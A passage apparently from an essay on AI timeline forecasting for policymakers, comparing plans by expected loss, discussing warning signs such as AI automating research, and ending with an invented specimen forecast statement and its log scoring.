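|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 10 | 50 |
| Wait for more evidence | 100 | 0 |
| Build capacity now, expand on warning signs | 30 | 15 |

The third plan has the lowest expected loss at any probability of early arrival between 18% and 64%. A government using it would not need to choose between 31% and 49%, or even between Erdil's estimate and one slightly above 50%. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments of this type, including technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Zvi similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

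The result depends on the losses as much as on the probabilities. If unnecessary emergency measures caused a loss of 20 instead of 50, they would become the best plan at any probability above 20%. Sarma and colleagues describe why such losses are hard to estimate. Premature rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Planners who choose a robust plan to avoid guessing dates may therefore have to rely on disputed estimates of these losses.

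Plans meant to expand later need warning signs that it is time to expand. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers reconsider any assumption of long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also warn against "trip wires" that would trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without dramatic changes in policy. People also argue about what a threshold means when AI reaches it.

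The second sign shows the difficulty. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads doesn't settle whether AI is near the threshold, because leading work may not be the same as substantially automating it. A fast takeoff might also leave too little time to expand anything after the sign appears. A sensible compromise is to set the date and evidence for a review in advance but leave the response open.

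All of these methods can become too vague to be useful. A range from 5% to 90% can hardly be wrong, so a range should accompany a central estimate, not replace it, so that others can still score the forecaster. Advice to prepare for many futures doesn't tell a ministry how to divide its budget. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint that an ordinary forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, is little help to officials unless they also know how their own choices would change that chance.

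### A specimen statement

This invented statement uses the numbers from the examples above:

> On 5 December 2026, I forecast when a leading AI company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI, as judged by a majority vote of three outside evaluators with an employee's access. The probabilities are conditional on no law, court order or published agreement delaying a frontier training run by more than 90 days before the date in question, and they allow for fast progress being more likely to provoke such a delay. If one occurs, forecasts for later dates are void. I give a 15% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028, 61% by the end of 2032, 80% by the end of 2040 and 91% by the end of 2060, which leaves 9% for later or never. If it comes by the end of 2028, there is a 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually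 all cognitive tasks within the following year. If it comes in 2029–2040, the chance is 30%. I put 40% weight on a model in which AI speeds up its own development, 40% on one in which computing power limits that development, and 20% on neither. These weights are judgements, and other weights on the two models that I consider reasonable would put the 2028 figure anywhere from 31% to 49%. I will review the forecast on 1 July 2027. If the best published score on Anthropic's capability index has risen by at least 14 points since the forecast was made, which I think is 50% likely, I will raise the 2028 figure to 52%. Otherwise I will lower it to 28%.

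The two possible revisions average 40%, as a good forecaster's revisions should. The review also provides a first test long before the milestone. If the condition holds until the end of 2028, the logarithmic penalty for the 40% forecast will be 0.92 if the milestone has arrived and 0.51 if it hasn't. A 50% forecast would be penalized 0.69 either way.
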